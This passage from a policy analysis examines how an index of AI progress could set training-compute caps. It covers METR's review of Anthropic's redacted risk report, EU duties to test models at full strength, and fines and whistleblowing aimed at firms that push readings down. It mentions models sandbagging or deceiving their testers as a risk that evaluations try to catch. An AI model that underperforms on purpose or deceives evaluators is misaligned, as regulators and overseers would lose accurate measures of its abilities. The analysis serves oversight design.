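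Private documents also gave a different impression from public ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of twofold, which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but outsiders couldn't have known how close the figure was to 2.

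In informal polls in October, employees gave a far larger number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up experiments 12 times as fast still has to wait for the training runs.

The public can check little of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes the estimates of algorithmic progress, which an index keeper would want. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

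Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could examine. It could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR did not request or receive access to unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

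In November 2026 a committee of the British parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, while broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions and accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to refuse to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. An index keeper with a legal right to the records wouldn't have to request them this way, but would still find it hard to show a sceptical public, or a developer whose cap had just fallen, why a reading was correct.

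### Duties to test models at full strength

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation in evaluations to draw out a model's best performance. They also commit to reducing the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that it deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging.

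The code concerns severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. It doesn't require a company to show how efficiently it could have trained the model. A company could fully meet the commitment with a model it had never prepared for a basket of mathematics exams, because the exams have little to do with those risks. The commitment would help most if the basket also tested the dangerous abilities the code covers, since the keeper could then compare the company's own safety results with the model's basket scores.

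The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further for the runs it would monitor, which use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to provide their training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If an index lowered the 10^24 cap over time, every legal run near the cap would be monitored until the cap reached 10^22, so the index's keeper could sample the data behind every model that mattered. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. A rival state would learn a lot from another country's best training code.

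Testing at full strength also requires the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a secure area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the weights match those the developer deployed. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined government. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

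### Rules that make a low reading worth less

Audits will miss some steering, so a regulator might also reduce what a developer gains from a low reading. One way is to write a yearly cut into the law and let the index only deepen it. With a default of threefold, the cap after t years is

cap = original cap ÷ the larger of 3^t and m(t)

where m(t) is the measured multiplier since the base year. Pushing the first year's reading from 3 down to 2 then changes nothing. But a developer whose methods improve faster than the default can still hide the excess. The next table gives the effective compute at the cap after one year, relative to the intended amount.

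| True yearly gain | Default of 3, honest reading | Default of 3, reading held to 3 or less | Default of 10, any reading up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 |

A default can be far too strict on honest firms. If the true gain is 3 and the default is 10, these firms get less than a third of the effective compute the law intended, and less than 3% after three years. Since published estimates run from 3 to 60, any choice of default is partly a guess. A low default, near 3, is easier to defend because it removes the benefit of the steering in this example and leaves larger gains to the audits.

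A default also makes random errors bias the cap downward, because a reading that is too high lowers the cap but one that is too low doesn't raise it. Suppose the true gain is 3, each year's cut depends only on that year's reading, and the reading is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.6. After five years, the cap will typically be 37% too low. Measuring from the base year every time, as in the formula above, stops these errors from accumulating.

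If the keeper suspects that readings are too low by a factor of up to 1.5, it can add a safety margin by dividing the cap by a further 1.5. A reading of 2 then produces the cap that a true gain of 3 requires. But a fixed margin doesn't make steering less attractive, since lowering the reading from 3 to 2 still raises the cap by half. It also leaves honest firms with only two thirds of the intended effective compute, and some of them might conclude that they are penalized for steering whether they do it or not.

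The margin discourages steering only if it depends on evidence. For example, the keeper could use the higher of the basket reading and the outside reading, so that a firm would gain nothing by holding down the basket reading alone. That rule makes the cap somewhat too low even when every firm is honest, because the higher of two noisy readings tends to be too high. With 500 questions in each set, the average error is about 11%. The rule would also tighten the cap when a firm had merely specialised in the outside tasks. A common cap would tighten for every firm, so rivals would have little reason to help the keeper find evidence of steering.

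Correcting the cap later can recover part of what a developer gained from a false reading. If an audit shows that last year's reading should have been 3 instead of 2, the keeper could set this year's cap at two thirds of its correct level. But the developer can go on using a model trained under the loose cap for years, and the lower cap also hurts honest developers who planned around the published number.

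Fines can target the firm responsible, but they have to be large. In the earlier example where all five developers steer, each gains $60 million by steering. If audits catch a steering firm 20% of the time and never accuse an honest one, the fine has to exceed $300 million to deter steering. If audits also wrongly accuse an honest firm 5% of the time, steering raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $400 million. An honest firm would then expect to lose about $20 million a year to mistaken fines. This is a strong reason to fine firms only for acts such as giving the keeper false records or submitting a model that sandbags, and to correct other low readings without blaming anyone.

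Evidence of such acts is likely to come from employees. Argentina's statisticians were the first to expose the false price index. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking many kinds of claim about AI. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, five of the eight proposals protect whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence, mainly to help find hidden chips. A whistleblower law for an index would also need to cover reports about training plans and test results, and let staff give the index's keeper trade secrets that they couldn't lawfully publish.

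Employee reporting works best when a company explicitly instructs staff to make its model score badly. An employee who sees the company stop buying exam data may think nothing of it, or may know only that a manager called the data a waste of money. Employees may also hesitate to report because they often own shares in the company, which could lose value if the cap tightens. Reports could also harm honest firms, because a disgruntled employee might describe an ordinary change of priorities as steering. The keeper could limit that harm by responding to a report with an elicitation audit and changing the cap only if the score rises.
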